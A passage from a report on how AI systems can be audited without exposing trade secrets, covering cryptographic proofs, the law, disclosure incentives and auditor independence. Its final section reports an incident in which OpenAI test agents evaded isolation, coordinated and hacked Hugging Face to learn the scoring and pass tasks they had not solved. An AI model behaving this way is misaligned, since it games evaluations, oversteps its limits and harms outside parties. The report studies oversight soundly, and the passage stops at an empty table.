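To prove this, the vendor turns the whole calculation, from weights to error count, into a long list of equations and also commits to all the intermediate numbers. Showing the auditor the numbers needed to check every equation would reveal the model, so the proof combines the equations into a claim that two polynomials (expressions such as 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1) are identical. The auditor then tests the claim at a random value of *x*.

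One random test is enough because two different polynomials whose highest power is *d* have the same value for at most *d* choices of *x*. When the auditor picks *x* at random from *p* possibilities, a false claim passes with a probability of at most *d*/*p*. If *d* is 1,000 and *p* is 2⁶¹, that is less than one in a quadrillion. Real systems use several rounds of such tests and add random numbers to mask the values that the vendor has to reveal.

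The auditor now knows that the committed model has an error rate of 3.7% on these applications, but has learned nothing else about its weights. The auditor also doesn't know which 37 applications the screener got wrong. If 30 of them came from women, the auditor would find out only by asking for another proof, with separate error rates for women and men.

### What proofs cost

Until recently, cryptographic proofs of inference were practical only for small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method produces a proof in milliseconds, but the proof contains some of the model's weights and activations.

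Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, developed with academic cryptographers. With FlashProve, a company commits to a model and then proves that each reply came from it. In the same month, Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next, which saves time by checking a random sample of the calculation.

| System | Largest model in the comparison | Cost of a proof | Main limitation |
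|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | Proves a simplified copy of the model |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Timed the main operations, not a complete proof |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 71 to 93 times the computing time needed to read the prompt | Proves a simplified copy, and the model's structure is public |
| FlashProve-Next, full settings | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds | Checks only a sample of the calculation |

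The figures come from different hardware and cover different amounts of text, so they show what is possible but can't be used to rank the systems. According to *Sable* (2026), which presents a rival system, FlashProve handled texts of 1,024 tokens, roughly two pages. *Sable*'s own proofs are fast for their size but don't yet hide the weights.

Proving the results of a fixed test could already be affordable. If the test questions take an hour of GPU time to read, a proof that needs 93 times as much takes 93 hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, it would cost $279, compared with the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lowest level of audit. But a company that proved every reply to every customer would need dozens of times as much computing power as it has now.

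### Whether the audited model is the one in use

A vendor could commit to one screener, prove that its error rate is low, and then sell a cheaper one. The proof would still be valid, but it would describe a model that customers don't use. Companies have ordinary reasons to make such changes. Song gives the examples of a provider switching to a smaller model when demand is high, rounding the weights to save memory, or shortening the hidden instructions.

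One answer is for the company to prove that a random sample of its real replies came from the right model. The company commits to all its replies before the auditor chooses the sample. If 5% of 10,000 replies came from a substitute model and the auditor picked 100, the chance that all 100 came from the right model would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Song proposes proving about 1% of replies, because a small sample can reveal substitution and a full proof for his small test model took about 103 times as long as the reply itself.

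Most proof systems, including FlashProve, work on a copy of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas companies run their models with rounded decimals. The two versions sometimes produce different words, so an honest company can't always prove the reply it gave. FlashProve-Next avoids this by checking the real calculation within a margin for rounding. But in its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Stricter settings check more samples, and the computation required grows roughly in proportion.

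Another solution uses secure hardware. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, customers' questions also go to an enclave, which confirms with each reply that it is running the audited model. The company would have to serve all its customers from secure chips.

Neither method shows that the test was a good one. Luck and colleagues found that a company that knows the audit data in advance can pass a cryptographically flawless audit with over 99% accuracy and get less than 30% right on new data of the same kind. Auditors therefore need questions the company has not seen. In zkLLMPoT, the company sees the questions once it has committed, so they cannot be reused. An enclave can keep them secret for the next audit.

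A company could also prepare many versions of a model and submit only the best. Trask and colleagues mention a frontier laboratory that tested 27 private versions on a public leaderboard and published the top score. A commitment prevents this only if the company has to say which model it will release before it sees any results. A proof about one model also can't show that the company has no other, more dangerous model in reserve.

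### What the law counts as a trade secret

A company that is not required to admit an auditor can refuse without a legal reason. Trade secret law matters when a statute, regulator or court demands information.

California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act, US federal law and the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets all apply roughly the same test. The information must be valuable because it is secret, and its holder must have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The order in which a developer feeds data to a model could easily qualify, but a model design that the company's researchers described at a conference could not. A bad score on a safety test is a doubtful case, because the company may gain customers by hiding it but a rival could not use the number to build anything.

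A company doesn't lose trade secret protection by showing a secret to an auditor who has signed a non-disclosure agreement, because such an agreement is one of the usual ways to make a reasonable effort to keep the information secret. Publication does end the protection, so the law gives companies much stronger grounds to object to publishing a secret than to sharing it in confidence.

Trade secret law exists mainly to punish people who steal or betray secrets. It doesn't give the owner a general right to withhold evidence. California's rules of evidence do let a company refuse to reveal a trade secret in court, unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice.

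### Redaction in California and confidentiality in Europe

California's SB 53 lets a frontier developer redact the safety documents it has to publish if the redactions are necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

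The developer first decides what to remove, and no official has to approve it. The record-keeping duty lets the state's attorney general check the removals later by comparing the two versions. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation of the law's publishing and reporting duties, a small amount for a company with billions in revenue.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the law. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. When the Commission demands access for itself or for experts it has appointed, it must state the legal basis, the purpose and the deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up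 to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 78 protects what the officials and experts find. Everyone involved in applying the Act must keep trade secrets and source code confidential. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, must store it securely, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article allows the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects, for example, people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

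Trade secrecy therefore does not justify refusing the Commission access, though it is a reason for the Commission not to publish what it sees. This is close to what advocates of confidential oversight want, but neither article gives a right of access to independent auditors whom the Commission has not appointed.

### Courts that balanced secrecy against other rights

The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 on a conflict between a company's secrets and an individual's rights (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too poor. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet argued that it didn't have to reveal a trade secret.

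The court ruled that the company had to explain, in terms she could understand, which of her data it had used and how they had led to the result. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because most people could not understand a complex formula. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the company believed that part of the explanation was a trade secret, it had to give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh her interest in the explanation against the company's interest in secrecy and decide how much she could see. A country may not pass a law that always puts the trade secret first.

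The decision concerns one person's right to an explanation, not audits. But the procedure would suit a dispute over audit access or redactions, because someone other than the company decides whether the information is a trade secret and how much protection it needs.

American courts have reached different conclusions in criminal cases. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), prosecutors in New Jersey relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely a suspect is to have contributed to a mixed DNA sample. The defense wanted to examine the program's source code before a hearing on whether it was reliable enough to use as evidence. The developer had offered an inspection, but on terms that could have made the defense's expert liable for $1 million for mishandling the material.

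The appeals court ordered disclosure of the code and related documents under a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it. The court told judges to consider, among other factors, how well the available means could protect the developer's intellectual property. Better protection therefore has a legal effect, because a company that can show its code safely, for example on an isolated computer, has a weaker reason to refuse.

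In *State v. Loomis* (2016), by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court didn't require disclosure. A judge had seen Eric Loomis's score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, before sentencing him to prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score without knowing how the program had calculated it, but the developer treated its method of weighing the answers behind the score as a trade secret.

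The court found no violation of Loomis's rights, partly because he could check the answers that went into the program and because the score was not the deciding factor. But it required warnings to judges, including one that the developer had kept the method secret. By checking the answers, Loomis could have learned whether the program had his criminal record right, but not whether it gave an answer too much weight.

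The rulings may differ more because of how the courts used the software than because of their views on trade secrets. In *Pickett* the program produced evidence of guilt, and the defense asked specifically for the code before the court had accepted the program as reliable. In *Loomis* the score was one of several factors at sentencing. Both cases concerned a defendant whose liberty was at stake, so neither ruling gives auditors a right of access.

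### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The most direct test of the trade-secret argument against AI transparency is a lawsuit over California's AB 2013 by xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary covers 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. The law doesn't require a list of individual works.

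xAI sued in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported, and argued that its datasets are valuable precisely because they are not public. It later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. The company makes two main constitutional arguments, along with a complaint that the law is too vague. Under the First Amendment, it says, the state may not force it to speak about how it builds its product. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not take private property without compensation, and xAI counts its trade secrets as property.

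The property argument has some support in older law. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property protected by the Takings Clause. Disclosure could be a taking if the government had promised confidentiality when it collected the data, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that the law allowed disclosure.

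In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which states can regulate more freely than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the property claim failed at this stage because it was too abstract. xAI needed to show that the particular information the law demands qualifies as a trade secret. California likewise argues on appeal that the company hasn't identified one specific secret it would have to publish.

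The appeals court heard arguments on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by November 28, Popular AI reports, and the duty to publish remains in force. The court will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, not whether the law is constitutional.

Competitors have complied without obvious damage. Hattingh, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have released their summaries. xAI has also published one. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's and xAI's summaries both consist of broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. This suggests that the law, as companies now apply it, reveals little of value to a rival or to an artist who wants to know whether Grok learned from a particular drawing.

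A cryptographic audit could in principle give the artist a better answer while requiring the company to publish less. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a company commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced the weights. Auditors can then request proofs about the committed data and weights, such as whether a certain drawing is in the dataset, without seeing the rest.

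If xAI eventually wins, the effect on audit laws would depend on the court's reasoning. A ruling that states can't force companies to publish details about their products could threaten the published summaries that Illinois will require from 2028. It would threaten the audit itself less, since the auditor sees the secrets in confidence.

### Which objections remain

These methods answer a large part of the objection about theft. An auditor doesn't need to hold a model's weights for a fixed test, so a rival who stole the auditor's files would get only test questions and scores. BSA's worry about consumers' personal data is even easier to answer, because an auditor can calculate a hiring tool's impact ratios without receiving any applicant's file.

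The methods are much less useful for documents and conversations. An enclave can't replace an interview with an engineer, and nobody can write an equation for whether managers took a warning seriously. For that work, companies still have to rely on vetted people, supervised rooms and the threat of a lawsuit, and the secrets most at risk are ideas short enough to state in one sentence.

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs also work best for questions that the auditor can specify beforehand. An auditor who sees something odd in the answers wants to change the test immediately, look at the failures and try again. Inside an enclave, the company may have to approve each change to the code, and a zero-knowledge proof hides the failures. Thorough auditing without exposure is therefore realistic for checking a specific claim, such as an error rate, but not yet for finding problems that nobody has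 thought of.

These protections don't reduce companies' fear of bad publicity, and a proof may even add to it. A company can dispute an auditor's method or suggest that the auditor made a mistake, but it can hardly dispute an error rate that it has proved itself. Protective orders limit what a customer's lawyer may do with an audit report, but they don't prevent lawsuits, and the lawyer can still use the report in court.

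Cryptography also cannot supply the standards that BSA says are missing. Without them, two auditors who receive the same valid proof of a hiring tool's impact ratio could still reach opposite conclusions about the tool.

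## Whether public exposure makes companies hide faults or repair them

A company that expects its audit to become public may repair its faults before customers read about them. Or it may stop looking for faults, or withhold the report. Economists have a simple argument for expecting companies to be open, but it holds only if outsiders know that an audit took place.

### Why a mediocre company might publish

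Suppose three vendors sell résumé screeners, and an auditor has given them scores of 90, 50 and 40 out of 100. Customers know that all three vendors were audited and what the scores were, but not which vendor got which. They pay each vendor according to the score they expect it to have. Nobody can fake a score, and publishing one costs nothing.

If all three vendors stay silent, customers expect the average score, 60, from each of them. The best vendor can do better by publishing its 90. Customers then know that the two silent vendors scored 50 and 40, so they expect 45 from each. Now the middle vendor gains by publishing its 50. The worst vendor then gains nothing by staying silent, because customers can work out that it scored 40.

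The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument, now known as unraveling, in 1981. If it held for AI audits, companies would publish their reports without a law requiring it. A company with a mediocre report would release it because readers would otherwise assume something worse.

The argument gets weaker if publishing is costly. The middle vendor gains only 5 points by revealing its score. If it expects lawsuits over the report to cost more than that gain is worth, it will withhold the score, even though everyone knows it was audited.

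### Silence when nobody knows who had an audit

Suppose now that each of the three vendors represents 200 companies, and that only half the companies in each group have been audited. A company that hasn't been audited has no audit results to publish and can't prove that it has none.

If the 100 audited companies with a score of 90 publish and everyone else stays silent, customers see 500 silent companies. These are the 100 good companies that never had an audit, all 200 middling ones and all 200 poor ones. Their average score is

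(100 × 90 + 200 × 50 + 200 × 40) / 500 = 54

An audited company with a score of 50 would therefore lose 4 points by publishing, so it does better to let customers think it may be a good company that hasn't been audited yet. The public sees 100 of the 300 audit reports, and those 100 are all excellent. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 how this kind of uncertainty lets companies hide bad news.

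A public register that lists each audit before anyone knows its result would remove the uncertainty. So would a law that requires an audit of every company in some group, as long as outsiders know which companies belong to it. New York City's hiring law requires such audits, but outsiders don't know which companies it covers.

### The missing reports in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary of each year's bias audit, but the city keeps no central collection of reports, and in practice employers decide whether their software is covered. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Two employers could buy the same résumé screener, and only one would need an audit because the other gives more weight to interviews.

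Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students look for audits on employers' websites in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Among 391 employers, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report.

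The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have posted the report where the students didn't find it. When the researchers emailed the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them, and one said it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs. Wright and colleagues introduce the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer owed one.

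Some evidence of hiding is more direct. Several audit providers said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Before the students began their search, one employer took down a report that showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer did not reply to the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool.

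An employer has a financial reason to pay for an audit and then withhold it. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 over a year. A discrimination case based on the published figures could cost much more, and no federal body has promised leniency to employers who publish because a city requires it.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working under the law. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, beginning with the claim that they must have handed over the wrong data. Another described clients who didn't collect data on sex or ethnicity and so concluded that their tools could not be biased. But some clients who had shared little data gave full access once the first results indicated a problem, so bad news delivered in private can also make a company more cooperative.

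### Whether only the good audits came out

If employers publish only flattering audits, the published results should make the software look better than it is. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. People in the audit industry had said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it.

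Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, assembled a larger collection and found less flattering results. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier count, because a single report contains about 30 ratios, so a few low ones can be spread over many reports. But it shows that many employers published unwelcome results. The New York evidence therefore supports the claim that some employers hide bad audits, but not the stronger claim that employers publish only clean ones.

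Missing data may still conceal a problem in a published audit. If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass a screener, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.9. But if another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and all were women whom the screener rejected, then only 45 of 150 women, or 30%, passed, and the ratio falls to 0.6. Some applicants' race or sex was missing in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

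The reports also tended to disappear. Of the 25 reports Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by one for 2024. Some employers or auditors erased the previous report by posting the new one at the same web address.

### Checking only the companies that published

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The staff also called the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the agency.

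The agency had taken its 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. An employer that published nothing was therefore unlikely to be checked unless somebody complained, and rejected applicants seldom know enough to complain.

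The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, but declined to set up a process for finding violators before anyone complains. It said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. If it now checks published audits more strictly but still doesn't look for employers that publish none, employers will have even less reason to publish.

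This problem should be smaller for frontier developers. The Illinois audit law will cover only a handful of famous companies, and journalists would notice if one of them published nothing. These companies could still hide faults within the audit, for example by limiting which records the auditor sees or by withholding passages from the public.

### Companies that withheld the worst cyberattacks

The best evidence that companies hide their most serious faults comes from a study of computer security. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that listed companies disclosed themselves with attacks that the companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. They found that, in the month of discovery, withheld attacks were associated with a fall of about 3.6% in the company's market value, compared with 0.7% for disclosed attacks.

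Amir and colleagues conclude that managers disclose milder attacks and keep quiet about severe ones. They estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already see a 40% chance that one has happened. That fits the theory, since silence protects a company only while outsiders have little reason to suspect an attack.

The gap between 3.6% and 0.7% probably has two causes. The withheld attacks may have been worse, and investors may also have punished the companies for hiding them. The study can't include attacks that nobody discovered, so it provides little evidence of how often hiding succeeds.

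The punishment for hiding an attack has to be large to change a manager's mind. Suppose an attack would cost a company 3% of its value if the company disclosed it and 3.6% if someone else did. On average, hiding the attack pays unless the chance of discovery is above 83%. A company that succeeds in hiding it also avoids the lawsuits that follow almost every known data breach. Amir and colleagues recommended stricter disclosure rules, and in 2023 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that gives listed companies four business days to report a cyberattack after they judge it material.

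### What AI incidents do to share prices

This study is difficult to repeat for AI. An event study measures how far a share price moves around a piece of news, after subtracting the movement of the whole market. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when most of their known incidents happened. Alphabet and Microsoft are publicly traded, but they earn so much from other products that a safety failure in one model may hardly affect their share prices.

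In the best-known example, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value, more than 7%, in one day in February 2023, after people noticed that its chatbot Bard had given a wrong answer in an advertisement. Microsoft had announced a rival AI search engine the day before. Investors may have cared less about the mistake than about the new threat to Google's search business, and one day's fall in price isn't enough to separate the two effects.

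Even a well-made event study would cover only the incidents that became public. If AI companies behave like the companies in the cyberattack study, the incidents they announced themselves would be the mild ones. A researcher who averaged the price falls after those incidents would underestimate what a serious incident costs a company and how tempted the company is to hide it.

### Repairs after a public audit

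There is also good evidence that publicity can lead to repairs. In February 2018, an audit called Gender Shades reported how often three commercial programs misclassified the gender of a face. It tested them on photographs of members of parliament with a wide range of skin tones. Each program was most accurate on either lighter-skinned or darker-skinned men, and all three were least accurate on darker-skinned women.

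*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the programs in August 2018 and added two companies that the original audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each program's highest and lowest error rates across the groups tested.

| Company | Named in the 2018 audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
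| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

The three named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their overall accuracy also improved, so they had not narrowed the gap between groups by doing worse on men.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is less informative than it looks. Nobody had tested their programs in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The auditors also did not choose at random which companies to name. Buolamwini led the original audit, so she had an interest in showing that it worked, although anyone with the photographs could repeat the measurement.

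The auditors had privately sent their results to the three companies on December 19, 2017, about seven weeks before the findings appeared in *The New York Times*. IBM released a new version 66 days after the warning, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. All three releases came after publication, but IBM's came only two weeks after, so its engineers had probably started work before the article appeared.

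Some of the improvement may have been specific to the test. The companies did not have the photographs, but the published paper described them well enough for an engineer to collect similar ones. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for women with darker skin, counting only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, while Raji and Buolamwini found a rate of 17%. A later government study tested 189 face-recognition programs on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

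The auditors needed only a customer account for this audit, so the companies could neither refuse to take part nor stop publication. Repair was the obvious way left to limit the embarrassment. The result carries over well to outside tests of chatbots and hiring tools, but it is a poor guide to deep audits, which require access to the company's records and staff. The repair also made the product better for paying customers, whereas a frontier developer may have to delay a release or make a model less useful to fix a safety problem.

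Other industries have had mixed results with publicity. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of audit systems outside AI, cites one study in which businesses followed food-safety rules better after inspection results had to be published, and others that found such schemes ineffective. In ten places that graded restaurants, inspectors gave inconsistent and inflated grades. Patients at 205 hospitals in England found the wards cleaner during inspection periods, which suggests that an AI company might also improve its practices for an audit and let them slip afterward.

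### What confidential reporting has done for aviation

People who favor confidentiality often point to aviation. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

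The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots and air traffic controllers to report dangerous situations. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses. So in 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone in aviation. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

For example, a pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude sends NASA a report. Analysts read it, call the pilot if something is unclear, and then remove names, dates and other details that could identify anyone. They put many of these reports in a public database and send urgent warnings to the FAA, airlines or manufacturers. Falco and colleagues describe an aviation system in which the public sees only approved analyses. That description fits a different program, which pools data from many sources at the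 MITRE Corporation.

NASA keeps the reporter's identity secret, and the FAA will not fine the reporter or suspend a license over the mistake, though it may still record that a violation occurred. The FAA waives these penalties only if the reporter acted unintentionally, sent the report within ten days, and had not been found in violation in the previous five years. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes.

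People in aviation have sent more than two million reports to NASA's reporting system, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The system has clearly persuaded people to describe their own mistakes, and its analysts have issued thousands of warnings, but no one knows how many accidents it has prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, and there was no comparable national group of pilots without the system.

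The number of reports also doesn't measure how dangerous flying is. If reports about an airport double, the airport may have become more dangerous, or pilots there may have become more willing to report.

Aviation's system for reporting mistakes supports secrecy for AI companies less than it seems to. It protects the person who made the mistake rather than the airline, and accidents go to investigators who publish their findings. A close equivalent for AI would let an engineer who accidentally switched off a chatbot's safety filter tell a neutral body without fear of punishment, but the company still couldn't keep a harmful incident secret.

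Anonymity would also be harder to arrange than in aviation, because only a few companies train frontier models, while thousands of pilots might have misread an instruction at a busy airport. A report that an unreleased model had tried to copy itself to another computer might identify the company even with the name removed, and colleagues could often guess who wrote it. Anonymous reporting would work better for near misses in ordinary AI systems such as hiring software, since many employers use similar products.

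Voluntary reporting has worked less well in American health care, where Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that it missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They recommend requiring AI companies to report certain incidents to an independent body, with voluntary reports and reports from the public filling the gaps. Mandatory reporting would reduce the advantage of staying silent, and voluntary reports could capture mistakes that have not yet caused harm.

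### What happens when the company no longer picks the auditor

Confidential oversight depends on an honest auditor, because nobody else sees the evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the strongest test of what makes auditors honest, a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions.

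The sample consisted of 473 industrial plants in two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. For 240 of them nothing changed. The other 233 joined a new system, which 3ie (2019), an organization that supports evaluations of development programs, describes as follows:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the plant.
- Independent agencies measured emissions again at randomly chosen plants to check the auditor's figures.
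- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations.

The auditors sent their reports to the state's pollution regulator, so the improvement did not require publicity, but it did require a regulator that could punish plants and now had figures it could trust. This is good evidence for confidential oversight, but only where the auditor is independent of the company and someone with power reads the report.

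The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from payment alone. But Raji and colleagues cite supporting evidence from other fields. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with factories they had visited before.

An AI auditor has the same reason to please a client. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both let the developer choose and pay the auditor. Gujarat's remedy would be fairly easy to copy for hiring tools. The city could charge each employer a fee, assign auditors at random and have a second auditor recalculate the impact ratios in a sample of cases. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be easy to pick rows of a client's data that gave "stellar results". A second calculation on all the records would expose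 that selection.

The experiment is harder to copy for frontier models. A second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney and get a similar number, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a model would deceive its users. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors, and there are currently few. A central fund could start immediately, and a second team could at least repeat the parts of an audit that produce numbers.

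### Publishing only the faults that remain

When the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects an audit firm, it keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls private for 12 months. If the firm fixes the problems in that time, the board never publishes them. Raji and colleagues suggest a similar form of restricted transparency for AI, along with a register of every audit result, at least in summary.

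Publishing a finding only if the company fails to repair the fault by a deadline gives it a reason to repair faults without giving it as much reason to avoid finding them. Suppose an auditor tells a vendor that its résumé screener penalizes career gaps. The vendor can change the screener and keep the finding from being published, or do nothing and see it published a year later. Someone independent has to confirm the repair, because otherwise the vendor could avoid publication just by claiming to have made one.

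A twelve-month waiting period may suit an accounting firm's procedures, but a frontier model may be obsolete by then. Applicants the screener wrongly rejected would also never learn why. The wait could be shorter for faults that are already hurting people, as in the facial-analysis audit, where it was about seven weeks.

Nobody has compared these rules directly for AI, but a city or state that requires audits of hiring tools could run the comparison. It would first register every tool, so that missing audits were visible. It would then choose at random which vendors had to publish their findings within 30 days and which could avoid publication by making repairs within a year. Independent testers would check all the tools again after six months. About 90 vendors in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference if 50% repaired their faults in one group and 70% did in the other.

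The testers would also need to know which faults the vendors had chosen not to look for. They could plant the same fault in a copy of each vendor's tool and see whether the vendor's staff found and recorded it. If publicity discourages companies from looking for faults, vendors facing quick publication would record the planted fault less often, even if they repaired published faults faster.

There are too few frontier developers for such an experiment, but the Illinois attorney general will receive their audit reports starting in 2028. If the office counted the faults in those reports each year, and auditors counted the tests the companies' own staff ran, researchers could see whether a fall in reported faults came from better models or from less testing.

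## Who decides what auditors may publish

The first mandatory audits of frontier developers, in Illinois, are still more than a year away, so in 2026 companies and their auditors decided by private agreement what the public would learn. Several of these agreements are known in some detail because METR opens its reports with a short statement of what the company could remove.

### The investigation at OpenAI

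In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on their ability to hack software broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 began to communicate and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring worked, so that the agents could pass tasks they had not properly solved. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

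OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms:

- The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data.
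- They had seven questions to answer, on matters such as the order of events, how the agents cooperated and why they joined the attack.
- OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13. The investigators did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's investigation and planned remedies.
- They took no payment but accepted free credits for running AI models, of which they used about $400,000 worth.
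- They could describe the scope and terms of their work in general. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.
- OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. The investigators' private report to the company had contained more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the others for the public.

The work depended on the credits, though they were not income. OpenAI provided about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Each investigator would have had to read about 70 transcripts a day to cover them all in six days. The investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the incident. The computing alone cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect for an entire audit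 at their lowest level, so a company could also narrow an investigation by providing fewer credits.

### What each limit could protect

Some of OpenAI's limits could have protected both its secrets and its reputation.

| Limit | What it could keep from rivals or attackers | What it could keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
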